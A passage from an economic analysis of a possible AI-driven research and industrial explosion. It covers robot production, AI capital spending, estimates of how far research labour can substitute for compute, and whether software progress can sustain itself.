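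In the earlier calculations, which used MacAskill and Moorhouse's own supply of AI researchers, a century of progress in a decade required research capital to grow 6.5-fold over the decade at σ = 0.8 and about 190-fold at σ = 0.5. In the factory calculation, doubling every two and a half years gives 16-fold growth, which is enough if σ is above about 0.76. Doubling every year gives about a thousandfold, which is enough at both values of σ. So the industrial explosion would make the forecast achievable at moderately low values of σ, provided that it began near the start of the decade and that laboratories received their share of the new equipment.

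### A robot that pays for itself in six months

The second calculation concerns the return on a single robot. MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that a robot costs $100,000, about the price of the best humanoid robots today, and replaces a worker who earns $50,000 a year. Because it works almost without a break, they count it as five workers, worth $250,000 a year. Electricity, computing and wear cost $25,000 a year. The robot earns back its price in a little over five months, and if the owners spend all the income on more robots, the stock can double in about six months.

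A robot that never stopped would work about 4.8 times as many hours as someone who takes six weeks off a year, so it would replace slightly fewer than five workers if it worked as well as they do. The quality of its work matters much more. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) reports that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing. If a robot did half as much per hour as a person, it would take a year to pay for itself. If competition from other robots then halved what the work was worth, it would take nearly three years.

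The price of robots might fall as well. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that solar panels became about 20 per cent cheaper each time the total installed doubled. If robots did the same, a 100,000-fold rise in cumulative production would make them about 97 per cent cheaper. Production would then reach a billion robots a year. At that point robots would do more work than all the people in the world, and their work could hardly still be worth $50,000 per human job.

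A quick payback gives people a reason to build robots, but the factories still have to be built. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge this and expect outside investors to pay for expansion until the rate of construction becomes the limit. Denain and Rivière estimate that limit. They put production in 2025 at about 16,000 humanoids, doubling every six months from a tiny base. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although Western companies could convert a car plant in six to ten months.

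Parts are a tighter constraint than buildings. A humanoid needs precise gears, called reducers, that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. The world's current output of two types of reducer would supply only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could raise that output 10- to 30-fold if demand surged, because making reducers takes far less precision than making chips.

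They then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027. They consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable three years later, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Ten million a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. They assume that people run the expansion, without superintelligent planners or robots that build robots, so their estimates may be too low for the world that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. Even ten million a year is a hundred times short of a billion, and reaching a billion would take between six and seven more doublings.

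Research would need only a small part of these robots. Trammell and Korinek put the number of human researchers at about 10 million. About 2.5 million robots working round the clock would supply as many hours as 10 million full-time technicians, and Denain and Rivière's range of clearly achievable production for a single year includes that number. If robots became good enough for laboratory work, a shortage of technicians could end years before robots transformed the wider economy. However, the robot in these estimates doesn't have very dexterous hands. Laboratory work would probably require more complex ones, which could triple the number of reducers each robot needs. Robots also wouldn't directly relieve the shortage of instruments and pilot plants.

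War production shows how fast manufacturers can expand when a government gives them priority. According to Denain and Rivière, American fighter aircraft production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year during it. The United States also built a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing in four years. This expansion relied on moving factories and workers from other uses, as when car plants switched to military vehicles. A government could do the same for laboratory equipment, which is a small part of the economy. It could not double all industry every year this way, because there would be no other industry to take the factories from.

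Natural resources would probably not stop the process early. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sunlight falling on less than 2 per cent of the oceans could supply a hundred times the energy people use today. Collecting that energy with present solar technology would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times the known and estimated deposits. They argue that the Earth's crust contains far more copper in lower concentrations, and that better technology may use less of it. Both solutions need new mining or materials technology, so at that point industrial growth would again depend on physical research.

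### How fast computing capital is growing

Computing power is the only kind of research capital already growing explosively. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. In January the four companies planned to spend at least $640 billion over the year, and by October they planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion. Some of this money is not for AI, and many of the new chips will serve customers, but the companies can later move those chips to research.

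Spending grew by 84 per cent, much more slowly than computing capacity, which grew 3.3-fold a year. If both figures describe the same period, capacity grew by a further factor of 1.8 for other reasons, such as cheaper computing, a larger share of spending on chips, or purchases by other companies. Spending could also rise without adding computing power if memory chips or electricity became more expensive.

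Research capital per researcher grew slowly in Growiec and colleagues' data, which suggests that laboratory capital is not having a comparable boom. The current investment therefore supports the third view for AI research but provides little evidence about battery laboratories or chemical plants.

Physical obstacles have slowed computing investment only slightly so far. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned 2026 investment from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Projects cancelled over the last three years were worth $85 billion, less than an eighth of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. Cunningham and colleagues also list electric power among the likely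 constraints, but don't estimate when it would become one.

Money may become scarce sooner. In the first nine months of 2026, the same four companies invested $496.7 billion, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. That was 93 per cent more than a year earlier, while the cash from their operations rose only 24 per cent, to $498 billion, so the large surplus they had a year earlier was almost gone. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* reports that these companies and Oracle together spent $31.8 billion more in the latest quarter than their operations generated.

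Companies can borrow, and spending is still forecast to rise. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America estimates the largest data-centre operators will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. If that estimate covers the same four companies, spending would rise by about 60 per cent, more slowly than this year. But PYMNTS Intelligence reports that 52 per cent of fund managers in the bank's November survey expected at least one of these companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

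### Whether investment can outrun the economy

Basil Halperin, one of the economists behind the model of linked research sectors, also has a forthcoming paper on why growth in computing might stop. Cunningham and colleagues summarise his argument as saying that we could "'run out of GDP'". AI investment can grow much faster than the economy only while it is a small share of GDP. If productivity doesn't rise fast enough, AI companies eventually can't increase that share any further.

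At current growth rates, that point is only a few years away. Erdil and Barnett put all American capital investment at about $5 trillion a year. If the four companies' spending kept growing by 84 per cent a year from about $730 billion, it would pass that total in a little over three years. At 60 per cent a year, it would take about four. Some of the spending is abroad, and investment in other countries could add to the total, but this would delay the limit by only a few years.

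The standard reply is the economic loop, in which AI that raised output enough would enlarge the economy that funds the capital. So far, most of the growth in computing capital has come from moving money towards AI, and only a little from output that AI has added. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies have paid for their spending largely with outside investment, which depends on what investors expect AI to earn, so the investment boom isn't evidence that the loop has begun.

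The loop takes over in time only if AI automates much of the economy before investors stop paying in advance. Higher output can then replace their money, and the chip stock can keep growing quickly. Otherwise, spending levels off and an AI company has to rely more on software.

Even then, the stock of computing power would keep growing, because each year's purchases would add to it and newer chips would do more for the same money. If computing has been getting 1.8 times cheaper each year, a constant budget would eventually let the stock grow at nearly that rate, close to the middle column of the first table. Assuming a fixed stock, as people do in the debate about software, is therefore stricter than assuming that spending stops growing. Laboratories and pilot plants have no similar price trend, so growth in physical research capital would depend much more on the larger budgets and cheaper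 robots that an industrial explosion is supposed to bring.

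## How far research labour can replace computing power: the measurements

The values of σ used so far for AI research come from data on factories or from thought experiments. Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to measure σ in AI companies, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and they infer σ from how much the companies increased their computing power per researcher in response.

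### From prices to σ

Suppose a laboratory wants a certain amount of research effort R as cheaply as possible. Let w be a researcher's pay and p the price of a unit of experimental compute. In the cheapest mix, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much to R as the last dollar spent on researchers, since otherwise the laboratory could move money between them and save. For the CES function, this means

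s · K^(−1/σ) / p = (1 − s) · L^(−1/σ) / w

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + σ · ln(s/(1 − s))

The last term is constant, so σ is the slope of a line relating compute per researcher to relative prices, with both on logarithmic scales. If researchers become ten times as expensive relative to compute, compute per researcher rises about threefold at σ = 0.5, tenfold at σ = 1 and a hundredfold at σ = 2. Whitfill and Wu give each company its own constant to allow for lasting differences between companies. They also assume that AI contributed no cognitive labour before 2025, so L is the number of staff.

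The data are rough. The staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees. The pay figures come partly from company accounts and partly from job advertisements and salary websites. p is the rental price of the processors that each company probably used.

The weakest data series is K, research compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated it for every company and year by dividing the compute used to train the company's released models by three, because The Information had reported that OpenAI spent three times as much on training compute as on research compute in 2024. In the discussion of the paper, a reader calculated that the estimated research compute for OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, although the company spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. Such an error is harmless if it is proportionally the same for every company and year, because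 it then changes only the constant.

### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ in two ways. The first uses the equation above. The second assumes that experiments have to grow with the models they are meant to improve, and replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can afford:

E = x · K / T

T is the compute used for training frontier models, and x allows for learning from smaller runs. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. One such experiment costs p · T / x, and the same cost-minimising steps now give

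ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) · ln T + constant

The table shows both estimates, with standard errors in brackets that allow for guesswork in the data.

| Data used | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
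| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |

On the full data, the 95 per cent range is about 1.3 to 3.9 for the first estimate and anything up to about 0.7 for the second. The second estimate is negative, which the model doesn't allow for σ, so it amounts to zero, meaning that research labour and computing power are used in fixed proportions. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their tests as qualitatively similar, but the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, and the estimate for 2020 onwards is too uncertain to distinguish from 1.

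They also checked whether something other than prices could explain the pattern. A change that made researchers more productive might raise both their pay and the compute they use, which would look like substitution. They therefore used local pay for skilled workers to isolate wage changes that came from outside the companies, and got similar results, 2.77 and 0.13.

The two estimates of σ fall on opposite sides of 1 because the price of compute fell sharply relative to pay, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. As compute became cheaper, laboratories bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, which implies a σ above 1. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive, because frontier models grew faster than compute became cheaper. Measured by the price of an experiment, the same rise in compute's share implies a σ below 1, because laboratories were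 spending relatively more on something that was becoming more expensive.

A further problem with the second estimate is that K is always a third of T in these data, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation and cancels, leaving only staff numbers to explain. The regression in effect tests whether, for a given amount of training compute, companies employed fewer people when people were relatively expensive. They didn't, but a company that hires good researchers as fast as it can find them would produce that result whatever the value of σ. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio of research to training compute has changed.

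The researchers don't choose between the two versions in the paper. The first has better data behind it. In favour of the second, they argue that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should not change σ, but it changes σ completely. They had earlier leaned towards the second version for this reason, while admitting that the argument fails if both versions are wrong.

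### What the estimates imply for an explosion

Whitfill and Wu then ask when software could improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips after AI has replaced human researchers. In the notation used here, the conditions are

- σ below 1: β < 0
- σ = 1: (1 − s) · λ > β
- σ above 1: λ > β

If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can keep rising only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could already have set off an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, so they conclude that a software explosion is plausible if σ is above 1 but not if it is below 1.

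This conclusion concerns only growth that speeds up without limit. A σ of 0.95 fails the test, as does a σ of 0.1, but 0.95 would still allow a large burst of progress. At the second estimate of roughly zero, additional thinking would hardly speed up research at all.

### Software that makes experiments cheaper

In the discussion of the paper, Tom Davidson objected to the condition for σ below 1. That condition leaves out the extra experiments that the same chips can run as software improves. With these included, and F standing for the CES function, the equation becomes

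growth of A = α · A^(−β) · F(A × experimental compute, A × inference compute)^λ

Whitfill and Wu gave the condition λ > β for σ above 1. Since F now rises in proportion to A, the same condition would apply at every σ.

They accepted the argument, provided that the same advances make both thinking and experiments cheaper. This may not hold, because most experiments involve training models while AI researchers run on inference compute, and the two efficiencies may improve at different rates. Davidson then gave each its own equation, with A_K for experiments and A_L for thinking:

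growth of A_K = α · A_K^(−β_K) · F(A_K × experimental compute, A_L × inference compute)^λ

growth of A_L = α · A_L^(−β_L) · F(A_K × experimental compute, A_L × inference compute)^λ

If σ is below 1, the slower of thinking and experiments determines the pace. Leaving aside negative values of β, an explosion then requires λ to be larger than both β_K and β_L. If σ is above 1, λ only has to be larger than one of them. Suppose λ is 0.6, β_L is 0.25 and β_K is 0.7. Thinking then improves fast enough to cause an explosion by itself, but experiments don't, so the outcome depends on σ. Even if σ is below 1, progress would not hit a fixed ceiling, because each experiment would keep needing less computing power. But that need would fall too slowly for progress to keep accelerating.

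In Whitfill and Wu's second version, where only near-frontier experiments count, the software term A cancels out because better software also raises the capability of the frontier model. Davidson replied that a laboratory could stop advancing the frontier for a while and train models of fixed capability with less and less compute. This helps only while experiments on those models remain informative.

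The argument also affects the measurement of σ. If software improvements let each processor do more research, the effective price of compute fell faster than its rental price. The two economists therefore replaced w/p with w · A/p in their first equation, assumed that software efficiency doubled every eight months, and obtained a σ of 0.89. This matches the lowest figure in the first column of the table.

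But the equation they gave in the discussion adjusts only the price. If the effective input is A × K, the quantity has to change too:

ln(A · K/L) = σ · ln(w · A/p) + constant

Leaving A out of the left side of the equation makes laboratories seem to respond less to falling prices than they do. If software efficiency and relative prices both followed steady trends, the two published slopes of 2.58 and 0.89 imply a corrected σ of about 1.5. The correction can move σ closer to 1 but not below it, because better software doesn't change what the companies spent, and compute's share of spending still rose as it became cheaper. The 0.89 is therefore not good evidence that thinking and raw compute are complements.

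### What AI companies spend on compute and people

Company budgets provide a second source of evidence, because an input's share of the cost equals its elasticity if a company buys the cheapest mix. Cunningham and colleagues prove this in general. In the cheapest mix, each price is proportional to what one more unit of the input adds to R:

p = μ · ∂R/∂K and w = μ · ∂R/∂L

The factor μ is the same for both. Compute's share of spending is therefore

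pK / (pK + wL) = (K · ∂R/∂K) / (K · ∂R/∂K + L · ∂R/∂L)

If doubling both inputs doubles R, the denominator on the right equals R, so the right side is the elasticity of R with respect to K. Even if companies don't choose the cheapest mix, the shares show what they believe each input contributes.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about 10 per cent went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs took 23 per cent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai.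 The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one group of models, without which it would be about 12 per cent.

These figures cast doubt on Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research compute was a third of training compute. Much of what The Information's report counted as training was probably experimentation. OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final runs. The multiple was about seven at Z.ai and three and a half at MiniMax, so it may vary between companies. The gap in computation is smaller than the gap in spending, because experiments leave processors idle more often than final runs do.

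The table below compares spending on compute with spending on pay to give compute's share of research spending. For OpenAI, it uses the $700 million in salaries cited by Ho and Whitfill (2025) in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* and Whitfill and Wu's assumption that salaries are 40 per cent of total pay. For the Chinese companies, it uses Epoch AI's figures for compute and staff costs and subtracts Denain and Wu's shares for final training runs, which cover slightly different periods.

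| Company and period | Research compute without final runs | Staff | Compute's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $4.5 billion | $1.75 billion | 72% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $110 million | $48 million | 70% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $160 million | $72 million | 69% |

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025, including final training runs, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else except inference. On that basis, compute's share is at least 59 per cent. Ho and Whitfill put OpenAI's share between 59 and 75 per cent, depending on which costs they count.

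All of these are above the 50 per cent that Davidson and Houlden assume. The next table shows the effect of raising the weight on compute to 0.7, given their 900-fold rise in cognitive labour and a fixed K.

| σ | R after the rise, compute weight 0.5 | R after the rise, compute weight 0.7 | Ceiling on R, compute weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 7.7 | none |
| 0.91 | 17 | 5.0 | 35 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
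| 0.71 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

At σ = 0.83, Davidson's lower value, the ceiling falls from 32 to 6. A larger weight on compute also weakens the feedback loop at σ = 1, where acceleration requires (1 − s) · λ to exceed β. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.25, their median r falls from 1.2 to 0.72. Ho and Whitfill reach a similar conclusion from other data. With compute's elasticity at two thirds, they divide their estimates of λ/β by three, which puts all of them below 1. These reductions don't apply if Davidson is right that the compute needed for experiments falls as fast as the compute needed for thinking.

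Cost shares could also understate what researchers contribute. A reader of Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that doubling the number of researchers at Anthropic would multiply its research output by 1.5, while doubling its chips would multiply it by only 1.18. The elasticity for researchers would then be about two and a half times as large as for chips, although Anthropic spends more on chips. Elasticities and cost shares could differ this much if the company can't find or absorb good researchers fast enough. The figures are guesses, but such a shortage would make 0.7 too high a weight for compute.

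A single year's budget gives the weight s, but estimating σ requires seeing how the shares change as prices change. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Ho and Whitfill say that AI companies were nearly doubling their staff each year. If OpenAI's staff grew at that rate and its pay per head stayed the same, compute's share of spending barely changed while compute got cheaper, which would fit a σ near 1. But this is one projected change at one company, and a rise in pay would alter the result.

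Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The statement doesn't give the current share, but since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, it must have started at 1 per cent or less. Coding inference supplies cognitive labour, so the growth shows that OpenAI found it worthwhile to use more of its research compute for such labour. It doesn't show how well cognitive labour replaces experiments, because AI may mostly be doing coding that employees would otherwise have done.

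The combined share of research spending that goes to pay and inference would be more informative. As AI makes cognitive labour cheaper, that share should rise if σ is above 1 and fall if it is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much AI companies spend on inference for research, and asked the companies to publish it.

### Experiments that could measure σ

Ho and Whitfill argue that statistical work on existing data has reached its limits and that researchers would now learn more from experiments. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much each researcher improves the software. Random assignment would avoid the main weakness of company records, which is that the most productive groups may also receive the most chips.

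Ho and Whitfill also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, a laboratory can replace many large experiments with small ones. A third proposal is to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data, since gains that depend on new data might be harder to obtain through software research alone. Ho and Whitfill accept that the most important tests may need enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have. People could also draw the wrong conclusions from good experimental data if they interpret it with the wrong growth model.

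Cunningham and colleagues suggest assigning teams random amounts of both labour and experimental compute. Since this is expensive, they propose a cheaper version that uses AI labour in place of human labour. A survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both would be cheaper still.

The three answers are enough in principle to work out λ, s and σ, but a doubling is too small a change to distinguish values of σ in practice. The table shows how much faster progress would be with more researchers and the same compute, if λ = 0.6 and the weights are equal.

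| σ | Twice the researchers | A hundred times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 26% faster | 8.5 times as fast |
| 1 | 23% faster | 4.0 times as fast |
| 0.83 | 22% faster | 2.9 times as fast |
| 0.5 | 19% faster | 1.5 times as fast |

No manager could reliably tell 22 per cent from 23. A randomised trial that only doubled the size of teams would need a very large number of them to detect the difference. This is a strong reason to run the trial with AI labour, because a company can give one team a hundred times as many AI agents as another far more easily than it can hire a hundred times as many people. The result would apply only to work the agents can already do.

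Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still listed the randomised allocations and the manager survey as data they would like to have, and reported no results from either. They called the existing estimates of σ inconclusive.

Work on the second of Ho and Whitfill's proposals has begun on a small scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review of past algorithms and some small tests by a team from the University of Chicago's XLab. The team found that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, and that researchers couldn't simply have scaled them up from smaller versions. This favours Whitfill and Wu's second version, in which experiments must grow with the models. But past researchers had more compute every year and little reason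 to look for advances that needed less, so their record can't show what automated researchers would find on a fixed stock of chips.

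## Whether software progress can sustain itself without more computing power

AI software became far more efficient over the past decade, but the number of computers running it also grew. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that training a language model to a given standard took 22,000 times less computing power in 2023 than in 2012. The case for a software intelligence explosion assumes that such gains could continue on a fixed stock of chips. Whether they could depends partly on how much of the earlier gain came from new ideas and how much from using older ideas on larger machines.

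### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold efficiency gain by experiment. They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more computing each version needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made the small model 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, a type of network in common use before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Published estimates for advances they didn't test, such as better training data, bring the total to about 76-fold, which is still almost 300 times smaller than the gain they were trying to reproduce.

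They then trained models of several sizes, and much of the missing gain appeared to depend on scale. Its main source was the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a lenient standard of accuracy and 29 times at a stricter one. Extending these trends puts its advantage at about 77-fold for 2017 computing budgets. At 2023 budgets, even an early form of the Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text multiplies efficiency by a further 3.7 at that scale, and all other changes multiply it by about 2.6. The total gain is roughly 3,360-fold, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale.

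A company with a fixed stock of chips can still benefit from an invention that needs scale, provided the stock is already large. A laboratory that had the computers of 2023 but still used LSTMs would have become several hundred times more efficient by switching to Transformers, without buying more chips. But a company with a fixed stock would miss the gains that come when old inventions become more valuable at larger scale. The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs rose from about 77-fold in 2017 to at least 352-fold in 2023 because computing budgets grew, yet a measure of efficiency over time includes that rise as algorithmic progress.

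Gundlach and colleagues illustrate how measured efficiency growth depends on the baseline, using a series of modern Transformers that share one design and use more compute each year. The models' efficiency appears to grow by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but shows no growth against a plainer Transformer with the same compute, because the modern design is always twice as efficient.

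The 352 figure comes from a very long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the 2023 compute budget is more than a million times the smallest in the fit. Few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, and better tuning might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two trends by a quarter, scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain. But they ran no experiments on training data, and their study stops in 2023, so it offers little evidence about later progress from reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

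### What happens when training compute stops growing

Growth models usually assume that capability is proportional to A × T, where A is software efficiency and T is training compute. On that assumption, better software can replace more chips without limit. Cunningham and colleagues contrast it with a deliberately extreme case in which all progress depends on scale:

capability = min(A, T) × T

The next table compares the two formulas with T fixed at 100.

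| Software efficiency, A | Capability if it equals A × T | Capability if it equals min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

In the last column, capability stops at T², because software beyond A = 100 needs larger training runs than the company can afford. Automated researchers could keep inventing algorithms, but the next generation of AI would be no more capable. Doubling T would quadruple the maximum capability. The measured difference between LSTMs and Transformers is much less abrupt, but the example shows how feedback that looks strong while compute is growing could disappear once that growth stops.

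Cunningham and colleagues also give a reply: laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large machines because their compute was growing. With a fixed amount of compute, they would look for different algorithms, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This resembles the caveat about XLab's review of past algorithms.

If so, the 76-fold gain at small scale is a low estimate of what a deliberate search could find. But nobody knows how much it would find, and choosing the right ideas would be difficult with a fixed stock of chips. Gundlach and colleagues note that an algorithm with large benefits at scale may look unremarkable in a small trial, or even do worse than the one it would replace. A laboratory that relied on small tests to save chips might therefore discard its best ideas.

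### How strong the feedback was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI progress was already sustaining its own acceleration. Their condition multiplies three elasticities:

r × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from software) > 1

As before, r is the returns to software research. The measure of capability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

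They set r at 1, because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last elasticity at 6.5 from the relationship between models' scores and their training compute, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. With r at 1, the next doubling of software efficiency takes twice as much research effort. For software progress to sustain itself, the 4.5 points therefore have to double research effort, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

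For comparison, they use the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. If they had gained nothing from Claude at the start, that is

4^(1/16) = 1.09

or about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by a little under half instead of doubling it. The three elasticities multiply to about 0.56, so the feedback was somewhat more than half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires.

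Each of the three inputs could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast software efficiency grows, and choosing a different one can reverse the conclusion. The next table shows how large the uplift over the 16 points would have to be, with research effort still growing threefold a year.

| Yearly growth of software efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Uplift needed over 16 points |
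|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | initial training of small models | 0.37 | about 790-fold |
| 2.5-fold | initial training of the largest models | 0.83 | 19-fold |
| 3-fold | initial training, the value used | 1.0 | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold | all stages of development | 1.1 | 9-fold |
| 10-fold | all stages of development | 2.1 | 3.2-fold |

With the highest estimate, the reported fourfold uplift would already be enough for acceleration. With the lowest, no plausible uplift would be.

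The value of 6.5 depends on the assumption that better software raises capability as much as more training compute does. If much of software's benefit appears only when training runs grow, the true value with fixed compute is lower and the threshold is higher. In the extreme example with min(A, T), the value falls to zero once A exceeds T.

The fourfold uplift is the weakest input. It is the engineers' own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. It also refers to Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the 16 points are measured up to Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. The calculation also assumes that research effort rises as much as engineers' productivity. If people's work and experimental compute have equal weights and σ is 1, a fourfold gain for engineers only doubles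 research effort, and the estimate falls from 9 per cent per point to about 4 per cent.

However, an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise in the return. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the return would now be about 19 per cent per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is increasing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

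Company spending offers another way to estimate the same elasticity. Estimates of the trade-off between training and inference imply that one index point is worth roughly as much as 15 to 30 per cent more inference compute. The effect on research effort is that percentage multiplied by inference's share of research spending. At 30 per cent, inference would have to take about half of all research spending to reach the threshold, and at 15 per cent even the whole budget would not quite be enough. No company publishes this share, and the trade-off estimates date from 2023, but the method shows how large a part of research AI labour would have to supply.

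Progress could also accelerate for a while and then stop because AI improves only part of the process. If two procedures each use half of the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating that procedure's compute would only double total efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern because AI is better at problems where it can easily check the answer, such as making existing code run faster, than at designing new architectures.

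### Doing more tasks and doing them with less compute

A single capability score doesn't separate which research tasks AI can do from how much computing power it needs to do them. Tadepalli (2026) builds a model around this distinction in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough weak researchers could replace any strong one, as standard models assume. That would imply that some number of first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

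In one model, research consists of many tasks that complement one another. AI can do some of them, and people have to do the rest. As software improves, the share of tasks that only people can do falls, and the research output that AI produces per unit of inference compute rises. An intelligence explosion requires both to change fast enough.

If only E improves, the tasks left to people become weak links like those in Jones and Tonetti's model. Even with unlimited AI labour, research effort can't exceed

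human researchers × (1/H)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ is now the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, halving H raises this ceiling almost sixfold. Part of the rise comes from people moving to the tasks that remain.

If only H improves, AI can attempt more tasks, but the same chips have to be shared among all of them. The company gains no AI workers, while ideas keep getting harder to find. For this reason, Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth.

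He turns the two requirements into ratios that have to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth of E / growth of research effort

capability returns = rate of decline of H / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

One analysis measures research effort by the number of staff at AI companies, which grows about 2.4-fold a year, or 0.86 as a continuous rate. Its central estimate for growth in efficiency (E) is 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 as a continuous rate. Dividing efficiency growth by staff growth gives efficiency returns of 0.92/0.86 = 1.07.

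Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so he infers the decline of H from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. He combines this with data on how working hours divide between short and long tasks. On his central estimate, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. H then declines at a continuous rate of 1.16 a year through software alone, which gives

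1.16 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.45

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations that drew each input from a range of values.

| | Central estimate | 95 per cent range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

In 37 per cent of the simulations, capability improves fast enough for an explosion but efficiency does not. The reverse happens in 7 per cent. Tadepalli concludes that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, and that learning its true growth rate would resolve 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs.

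He combined four estimates of efficiency growth, and they disagree widely. The next table divides each by the same growth in research effort.

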